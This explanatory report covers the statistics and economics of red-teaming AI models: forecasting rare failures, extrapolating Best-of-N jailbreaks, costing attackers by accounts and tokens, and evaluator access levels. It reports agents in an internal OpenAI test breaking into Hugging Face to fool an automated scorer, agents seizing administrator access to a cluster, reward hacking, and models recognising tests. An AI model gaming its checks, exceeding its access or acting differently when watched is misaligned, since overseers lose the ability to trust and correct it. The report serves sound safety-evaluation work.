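Test sets often contain many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. The standard correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. If none of the prompts produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 2% instead of 0.6%.

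If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each one on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If that trial fails, the exact formula with n = 1 gives an upper bound of 95% on the success rate, which is nearly useless. To show that such campaigns succeed less than 10% of the time, a red team would need to run 29 of them, each starting from scratch, without a success.

A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose it would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. A campaign that doesn't break the model is then nine times as likely if the model is safe, so that result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. By Kaur's calculation, a test with fixed prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to distinguish equally well between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.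 But testers have to measure the campaign's success rate on a model they know to be unsafe, and developers almost never report that rate.

The zero and near-zero results that developers publish are also hard to put into the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at one such result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each tried 30 times, and Google's came from a test that allowed 5 to 30 tries depending on the task. None of these is a count of independent queries.

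### Replaying real conversations

The rule of three also requires test queries that resemble real use. Kaur found that prompts in two popular test sets resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' queries. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

Developers can get realistic queries from their own records. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared them with the rates after release.

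The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many.

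Outside testers can try the same thing by replaying public data. OpenAI replayed roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the forecasts were weaker but still informative. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that replays become imprecise when failures are rare enough. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will almost certainly not appear among 100,000.

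### Forecasting from near misses

A query that gets a safe reply in a test may get a bad one if it is sampled again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this risk to forecast failures that never occur in the test. They start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, a single reply will almost certainly look fine, but the query is much riskier than one with a chance of 1 in a billion.

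They then look at the riskiest queries in the sample. According to extreme value theory, the maximum of many independent measurements tends towards one of three known types of distribution, under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the type called Gumbel, once they have converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

For a Gumbel-type tail, the share of queries above a given score shrinks exponentially as the score rises. Its logarithm therefore falls along a straight line:

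ln(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line's two parameters, a and b, to the ten highest test scores. They forecast the score of the riskiest of n queries by extending the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On a straight line through those two points, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds:

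| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·¹⁹, or 6.5% |

The same fit can forecast how many queries exceed some dangerous threshold, or the chance of at least one bad reply in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

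### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The targets were four Claude models from 2024 or earlier. For each forecast, they used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. But 72% were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by far more. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

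About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, forecast too low 72% of the time.

The tests extrapolated across at most about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require generating nearly that many. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude.

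Most of these tests also counted a failure only when the target replied with one exact sentence. A tester can compute the chance of that reply in a single pass from the model's output probabilities. To find the chance of *any* useful answer, Jones and colleagues had to sample 100 to 500 replies per query. A forecast from 900 queries with 100 replies each takes 90,000 target calls, which a tester could instead use to send 90,000 different queries. The forecast saves calls only if it extends beyond 90,000 queries or if testers can measure elicitation probabilities with fewer calls.

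Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of rare harmful replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. They altered the target's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, then sampled from this unsafe version. They weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original target divided by its probability under the unsafe version. For example, a reply with a probability of 1 in a million under the original and 1 in 100 under the unsafe version counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. However, testers need the target's parameters, which outsiders usually can't get for a closed model.

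Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the target's replies. It moves towards rare behaviour in stages, keeping the most extreme prompts at each stage and generating new ones near them. If one prompt in ten passes each of four stages, the final behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In their tests, which measured extremely long or repetitive replies, as few as 200 queries were enough. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

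### A cheap attacker model or an expensive one

Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to allocate the budget of a red team that wants to find the single query with the highest elicitation probability. The team can have Claude 3.5 Haiku write many queries or the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet write fewer. The experiment assumed that a Sonnet query costs 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query, and the total budget was enough for 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku queries. The researchers sampled 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, extrapolated to the number of queries the budget could buy, and picked the model with the higher forecast.

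In one case, Sonnet's queries were better than Haiku's at equal numbers, and Sonnet's line also rose faster. The forecast still correctly favoured Haiku, because the budget allowed ten times as many Haiku queries.

The forecast correctly identified the better attacker model in 63% of 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' best queries differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. It therefore helps modestly overall, and more when the choice matters most. The forecasts also tend to be too high, especially when they extend further. Haiku's forecasts have to extend 10 to 100 times further than Sonnet's, so this bias probably favours Haiku, the cheaper model.

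The experiment counts only the compute used to write queries. If writing a query takes 1 unit with Haiku and 10 with Sonnet, and running the target on either query takes another 10, the totals are 11 and 20 units. A budget of 50,000 units then allows about 4,500 Haiku queries or 2,500 Sonnet queries, instead of 50,000 or 5,000. When the target needs a lot of compute, the better attacker model is more often the right choice.

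### From 100 attempts to 1,000

An attacker can also send variations of the same request until one works. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the success rate of such attacks at large numbers of attempts from a much smaller test. The obvious method, which uses each request's observed success rate to calculate the chance of at least one success in, say, 1,000 attempts, can underestimate the risk. If a request failed 100 times out of 100, its observed rate is zero, so this method predicts that it will never succeed.

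Feng and colleagues assume instead that the requests' true success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this leads to a simple formula:

share unbroken after N attempts = share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

The test results determine α, which depends on how many requests have very low success rates. If 60% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 30% will still be unbroken after 1,000.

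One test of this kind of prediction used 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two targets (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two scorers. Predictions for 1,000 attempts per request, based on 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and about 6 at most. The obvious method was off by 12.04 on average. These are good results, but the extrapolation was only tenfold, and attacks on both targets succeeded on at least 72% of requests within 1,000 attempts. A target on which attacks rarely succeed would be a harder test.

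The Beta assumption can also fail. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests worked almost every time, some rarely, and many never in 100 attempts. A single Beta distribution can't fit that pattern. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used about 10,000 attempts and found that success rates don't follow any fixed power law.

### Where extrapolation breaks down

All these methods treat the test queries as a random sample of future queries. The simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' study fit this assumption because they wrote their queries without seeing any replies. A real attacker learns from the replies, so the thousandth query may be far more dangerous than the first. For example, data from ready-made attacks would not have predicted how well Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack worked on the same defence. Once an attacker has found the right prompt, a failure that occurs once in a billion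 ordinary queries can occur on every attempt.

Ordinary users also change what they ask, and even rewording a question can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the target, and some of the new versions were thousands of times more likely to get a harmful answer. They report accurate forecasts of the worst case on unseen queries. However, this was a fairly easy test because they split the rephrased requests at random, so almost every request had versions in both the test data and the "unseen" data.

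Changes in use caused surprisingly little error in OpenAI's forecasts. Williams and colleagues separated the effect of changed conversations from the effect of an unrealistic test environment, such as tools that behaved differently than in the real product. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. However, the forecasts covered successive versions of one chat product, and use could change much more when people start using a model for a new kind of work.

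If a target behaves well whenever it recognises a test, more queries of the same recognisable kind only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Replayed conversations help because models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in them as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

The hardest failures to forecast are the kinds that don't appear in the test sample. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt type that makes up one in a hundred million queries. A test of a million queries would probably miss it, but a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred cases. If the riskiest test queries all belong to common types, the fitted line describes only those types.

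Schwarzer and Niekum tried Jones and colleagues' forecast on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, extending it from 250 prompts to only 2,050 gave a result that was too low by a factor of about 60. They suggest training models so that their riskiest scores follow the line the forecast assumes, which reduced the squared error on these prompts by a factor of about three. They also warn that a model trained this way may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer.

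Testers can estimate the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure they haven't seen before. The Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 50 kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance is about 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough.

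In tests based on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound on new kinds of failure below 10%. If about as many queries had produced no failures at all, they would have bounded the overall failure rate at 0.1%. Relying mostly on cheap AI labels reduced the number of sessions that needed careful checking to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943. The bound also counts every new kind of failure equally, whether the agent misnames a file or deletes a database.

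## How can a red team's budget be derived from the attacker it represents?

A safeguard test should show whether real attackers could get past a target's protections, so the red team's budget should depend on the reference attacker's money, time and skill, not on the target's compute. Security engineers described attackers in these terms long before chatbots existed.

### Points, levels and a named attacker

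The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, rates attacks by their *attack potential*. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, lists the five factors in this rating: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. The rating adds up points for each factor, and a higher total means a more demanding attack. The developer states what attack potential it assumes, and evaluators test whether the product resists attackers with that potential.

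Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, give some of the ranges. Time earns 1 point for less than a week and 19 for more than six months. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for several experts, and knowledge from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets. A layman who works from public information for over six months scores 19, and a team of experts who have critical secrets and finish in less than a week scores 20 (1 + 8 + 11). If opportunity and equipment are the same, these two attacks count as about equally hard under the scheme. Compute has no factor of its own, but it would probably go under equipment, and a cap on queries under window of opportunity.

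RAND, an American research organisation, classifies whole hacking operations. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of "operational capacity":

| Level | People | Time | Money, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1, with some security expertise | several days | $1,000 |
| OC2, lone professionals | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | several months | $1 million |
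| OC4, leading state-backed groups | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million |
| OC5, the top states' highest priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion |

OC3 closely matches the EU code's example of ten professionals with several months and €1 million. The levels also include things the attackers already have, such as hacking infrastructure or legal cover from a state. Anyone converting a level into a compute budget has to decide whether the money also pays the staff. At OC4, wages of $100,000 a person would use up the whole sum.

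RAND designed these levels for the theft of a model's parameters and excluded misuse through ordinary accounts. The AI Security Institute's principles cover such misuse in five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. The developer considers the attacker in the first step, but has to work out what that attacker can spend.

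*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) derives a red team's budget from a reference attacker for a hypothetical developer. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. This person doesn't fit on RAND's scale, where each level includes all the abilities of the levels below. The novice may have nearly three times as much money as an OC2 professional but less hacking skill than an OC1 amateur.

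The red team gets at least everything the novice could get, including other AI models, a cash budget and jailbreaks from black markets. Its members are also better at jailbreaking than a typical novice. Clymer and colleagues pay them a bonus for success and exclude anyone with shares in the developer, because people who want the model released may not try hard.

The pace of the test matters too. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get every answer on the test list in one sitting. In the example, a real novice can use only about three answers a day, and the developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

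Many real exercises give testers much less than this. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that past exercises gave human red-teamers between 30 minutes and two weeks, and one capped messages at 30 words. Such limits make participants' results comparable but narrow the range of risks the exercise covers. Even two weeks is closer to OC2 than to the several months of OC3.

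### When is an attack worth the money?

An attacker's savings limit what they can spend, but how much they will spend depends on the prize. An attack is worth running while

chance of success × payoff > cost

If each attempt costs 1 cent and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, one success costs $100 on average. If a success is worth $1,000, the attack is profitable. At 26 cents per attempt, the average cost rises to $2,600 and the attack loses money, unless the attacker can reuse the jailbreak or sell it. A jailbreak that works 100 times, for $1,000 each time, would be worth $100,000.

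Cerruti applies this reasoning to safety tests in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 post on Hugging Face. A high payoff can justify generating huge numbers of prompts or using other models to improve them. A model that looks safe under a small test budget may therefore be unsafe against an attacker who spends as much as the payoff justifies. Cerruti recommends assessing risk at several levels of attacker effort and stating the conditions each safety claim covers. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also says that companies should account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, which are their policies for dangerous capabilities.

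Someone who wants to start an epidemic probably isn't doing it for money. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure cost in time, and ask experts how long would-be attackers would keep trying. Their estimate of risk is roughly

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The average accounts for some people giving up sooner than others. Suppose a plan needs 60 answers from the model, which takes 20 days at three answers a day. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days of work, the plan takes 60 days. If half of the attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, and those who persist are equally likely to succeed with or without the safeguards, the safeguards prevent 90% of the successes.

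The red team's task is to measure those 40 days. If it has only a week, it can learn that the safeguards hold for a week, but somebody has to extrapolate to the remaining days. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and the experts' guesses about persistence are probably among its weakest parts.

### From $30,000 to a number of attempts

As an example of converting money to a budget, suppose the novice at the top of the range has $30,000 and is attacking a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The example assumes that all the money goes on getting past the safeguards. This overstates what a real attacker could spend on that step, since they also have to pay for the rest of the plan.

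1. The attacker hires a jailbreaking expert for 100 hours at $100 an hour, which leaves $20,000.
2. AISI's runs of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or 85 cents per million tokens. At that price, $20,000 buys 23.5 billion tokens.
3. Each attempt takes one attacker call and one target call. At 6,000 tokens per call, the average on OpenRouter, an attempt costs about 1 cent, so the money pays for almost 2 million attempts.
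4. The company closes an account after 200 target calls. If a replacement costs $50, this adds 25 cents to each attempt, and the money pays for only about 77,000.

Those 77,000 attempts use up 384 accounts. With ten accounts active at a time and 40 calls a day from each, they take a little over six months. The wages, account price and number of calls before closure are guesses. The token price is a real cost, but it comes from long agent runs, in which a model rereads much of the same text at a discount. Separate short conversations would probably cost more per token. Even at five times the token price, the attacker could still afford 66,000 attempts, because most of the money goes on accounts.

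Suppose 50 such people attack the model over a year. If they work separately, the red team can still represent one of them, but a small chance of success becomes much more serious, because if each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If they share everything they learn, they are more like a single attacker with 3.8 million attempts and 5,000 hours of expert help. That's the worst case, since real attackers would duplicate some of each other's work.

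Prices may also fall while the model is in use. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) reports that better algorithms have given roughly threefold yearly gains in effective compute. This isn't a trend in token prices, but a threefold fall is a reasonable figure to try. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Attempts | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77,000 | 1 |
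| Tokens cost a third as much | 79,000 | 1.03 |
| No expert, so all $30,000 goes on attempts | 115,000 | 1.5 |
| A new account costs $5 instead of $50 | 568,000 | 7.4 |
| The company never closes accounts | 2.0 million | 26 |
| 50 attackers share everything | 3.8 million | 50 |

The number of attackers who share their findings affects the result most, and it's also the hardest factor to know before release. Account closures have the second-largest effect. The price of tokens has little effect here, but it matters a great deal if people can download the target and run it themselves. AISI paid $1.19 for 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that price, $20,000 would pay for 140 million attempts, and nobody could close the attacker's account.

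The red team can do the same work for much less money. If the developer exempts testers from account closures, 3.8 million attempts cost about $39,000 in tokens, compared with the $1 million the 50 attackers spend. The 5,000 expert hours would still cost $500,000. Expert time is much harder to match than compute, at least until AI attackers can replace most of the experts' work.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar exemption. In their main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but each time an account would have been closed, time is added to their score. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods the team can't use.

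A reference attacker also makes published prices easier to interpret. The AI Security Leaderboard put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at $14,000 or more. This novice could afford $14,000, so the estimate alone doesn't show that either model is safe from such a person.

### After somebody finds a jailbreak

The smartcard version of the attack-potential score separates *identification*, the work of finding an attack, from *exploitation*, the work of carrying it out again. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) adds the two scores because a complete attack needs both. But people who copy a published jailbreak skip most of the identification, so they need a much smaller budget than the person who found the jailbreak.

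To test what an attacker could do by copying other people's jailbreaks, a red team can start with everything already public and make only a few attempts. It also has to repeat the test after release. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the red team keeps searching social media and black markets for jailbreaks for as long as the model is available. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price falls to what a novice might pay.

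How quickly a developer has to respond to a jailbreak depends on how long the harm takes to carry out. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took about three months to cross the danger threshold because novices still needed time to finish their plans, so a fix within a month would come in time. But a fix after a month would not stop someone who needs only a few answers and can act on them the same day. The paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem.

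### Unknown attackers, states and the model itself

This approach depends on knowing who the attackers are, and testers often don't. RAND warns that publicly known attacks are only a subset of real attacks, and that most advanced, persistent attackers go unnoticed for years. A budget based on known cases is therefore probably too small. Testing at several budgets helps, but it can't reveal attacks the red team never thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources.

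No red team can match a top state's budget. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people working for three years takes 3,000 person-years, about 7,800 times the effort of ten testers working for two weeks. Comparing costs understates the difference, because states already own many of the tools. As RAND points out, they may spend far less on a new attack than someone who had to develop everything from scratch.

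*AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that commercial red teams can generally represent OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but give little assurance against OC5. It calls for specifications for elite red teams that cover their members, resources and permission to attack. A developer without such a team can still state the highest level it tested against and make no claim about higher levels.

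When the concern is the model's own conduct, there is no outside attacker whose budget the red team can match. The model doesn't buy tokens or accounts, so the economic calculation doesn't apply. The closest equivalent is the resources the company will give the deployed model, such as time, tokens, tools and number of copies. If an agent will work for a week at a time, an oversight test that stops it after an hour is too short. The number of tasks also matters, because even a rare failure can occur in a large deployment.

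This gives the model a budget, but testers still don't know how hard the model would try to get past its overseers, or whether it would behave the same way in a test. Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only help for human novices. They argue that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that such help would serve, and that models in 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The second argument looks weaker now that models such as GPT-5.5 often show signs of recognising a test.

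### Access in place of time

Developers can partly make up for a red team's limited time by giving it access that attackers don't have. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give the red team advantages such as full knowledge of the protections and loosened thresholds, because real attackers may put in more effort than the red team.

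The Common Criteria points give a rough idea of how much time such access could replace. Critical knowledge is worth 11 points, while increasing the attack time from less than a week to more than six months is worth 18. On that scale, a briefing from the developer's engineers could make up for more than half of that difference. But the scale wasn't made for language models, and nobody has shown that the same trade-off between knowledge and time applies to them.

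Testers could measure how many uninformed calls one informed call replaces by running the same attack with and without the extra access. If an informed red team achieves in 100 target calls what an uninformed one achieves in 1,000, each informed call replaces ten uninformed calls. Two weeks of informed testing would then represent about 20 weeks of uninformed attack, if the ratio stays the same at larger budgets. Extra access can make a large difference, as it did when Nasr and colleagues' search used information about how the MELON defence worked.

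Extra access can also make a target look weaker than it is. Smartcard evaluators sometimes work with "open samples" or with samples whose secrets they know, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has guidance on rating attacks fairly in such cases. An attack that depends on a secret may be useless to anyone who doesn't have it. AI red teams can check for this by repeating each successful attack on the version customers get. If the attack still works, the extra access only saved time. If it fails, the developer has learned about a weakness but shouldn't count the attack as a success against the released system.

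Access is a poorer substitute for a large number of people. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the participants together did better than the best individual. Documentation might have helped that person break a few more scenarios, but it wouldn't have supplied all the different ideas of more than 500 people.

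## What time, compute and access do outside evaluators get, and what does more of it buy?

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an internal OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages to examine. If each person worked eight hours a day, they had 144 hours in total, or about seven seconds per message.

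The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, help analyse the transcripts. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that they didn't notice it lying but aren't confident they would have caught a lie. Checking by hand solves only part of this problem. If people checked the model's account of 300 randomly chosen messages and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, or 700 errors in 70,000 messages. A model could hide something by misreporting only the few messages that matter.

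Even so, six days were enough to correct the accepted story of the attack. The agents could already work out the answers to their test, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had got the answers. Outsiders had believed that the agents wanted the answer key. The investigation also found more agents and more message boards than outsiders had known about, according to the Platformer article.

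The investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13. OpenAI's own report describes agents gaining full administrator access to a research cluster between July 13 and 19, but the investigators' scope excluded this, along with earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's plans to fix the problems. The investigators couldn't have learned what happened on the cluster by spending more days on the same material.

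### What developers have promised to provide

Besides compute, staff and time, the EU's code of practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. The code doesn't spell out what these mean in practice, so Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose an access level for each:

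| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they get | Term in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the written reasoning | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
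| AL3, white-box | See all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or when the release depends on the result |

Deeper access can replace many queries. If a model gives one specific dangerous reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a tester who can only read replies needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities can measure the probability of that reply in a single pass, provided they know which reply to look for.

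Some useful kinds of access don't require seeing the model's internals. Evaluators who can read the model's reasoning can better tell whether it failed a task because it lacked the skill or held back. With a version that has no refusals or filters, they can measure capabilities that those safeguards would otherwise hide. Evaluators who have to wait for the public release get neither kind of access, and rate limits may leave them with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result.

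The right access level depends partly on how much more capable the new model is, which the evaluators are there to help find out. A developer that expects a minor update could offer AL1, and the limited test might then miss evidence that the update wasn't minor. It would be safer to start with more access than the developer thinks necessary, at least for the first few days.

The taxonomy has three dimensions, which are model access, information and time, and evaluators often get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, at most about a quarter of the 20 business days that the EU code suggests for most evaluations. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and repeat surprising results, which reduces both false alarms and missed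 dangers. Compute should probably be a fourth dimension, since an evaluator with full access but a small token allowance may still have to stop long runs early.

More access also creates risks and work for the developer. Evaluators could leak its methods, carry knowledge to a competitor, or use an unfiltered model to do harm. Staff have to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, limited permissions and on-site reading rooms. The security risk is real, though. In its *Updates*, METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

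In the United States, outside access still depends mostly on what developers volunteer. Nothing obliged OpenAI to publish as much as it did about the Hugging Face attack or to invite investigators. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Moving evaluators into the company

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before a model's release. METR argued in January 2025 that this doesn't manage risk adequately, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in an internal test. An evaluator who worked only during the week before each release might never have seen the relevant transcripts.

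In early 2026, METR ran a broader assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. A single four-week assessment window covered all four companies.

Anthropic went further in the autumn, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto what they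 publish, though it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

This was a real change from the earlier terms. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review, written under those earlier terms, of one section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing from it.

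The table compares five of METR's 2026 engagements. The last column assumes five working days a week and counts everyone as full-time unless METR's figures show otherwise, so its figures for the three shorter engagements are upper limits.

| Engagement | What METR examined | People and time | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring, March | Part of the internal systems for monitoring agents | 1 person, three weeks | 15 |
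| Hugging Face attack, August | Mostly one week of agents' behaviour | 3 people, six days | 18 |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October | The internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour | 2 people, three weeks | 30 |
| Anthropic's misalignment section, October | The internal Risk Report | 3 authors | not stated |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | about 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | about 140 |

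The two tests of monitoring systems are the closest to ordinary red-teaming, and both found several new vulnerabilities. So one or two skilled people with inside access can get useful results in three weeks. But finding nothing in 15 or 30 person-days would have been weak evidence that the systems were sound.

### What eleven weeks bought

METR's largest engagement in the table was a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

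METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

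More weeks would probably have narrowed that range only a little, because so much of the uncertainty comes from choices about the analysis rather than a shortage of data. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Running the older models again with better elicitation might help decide between these explanations, and would take compute more than time.

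One of the more important findings came from reading the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version, which METR could also read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found a true figure above 2 plausible. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

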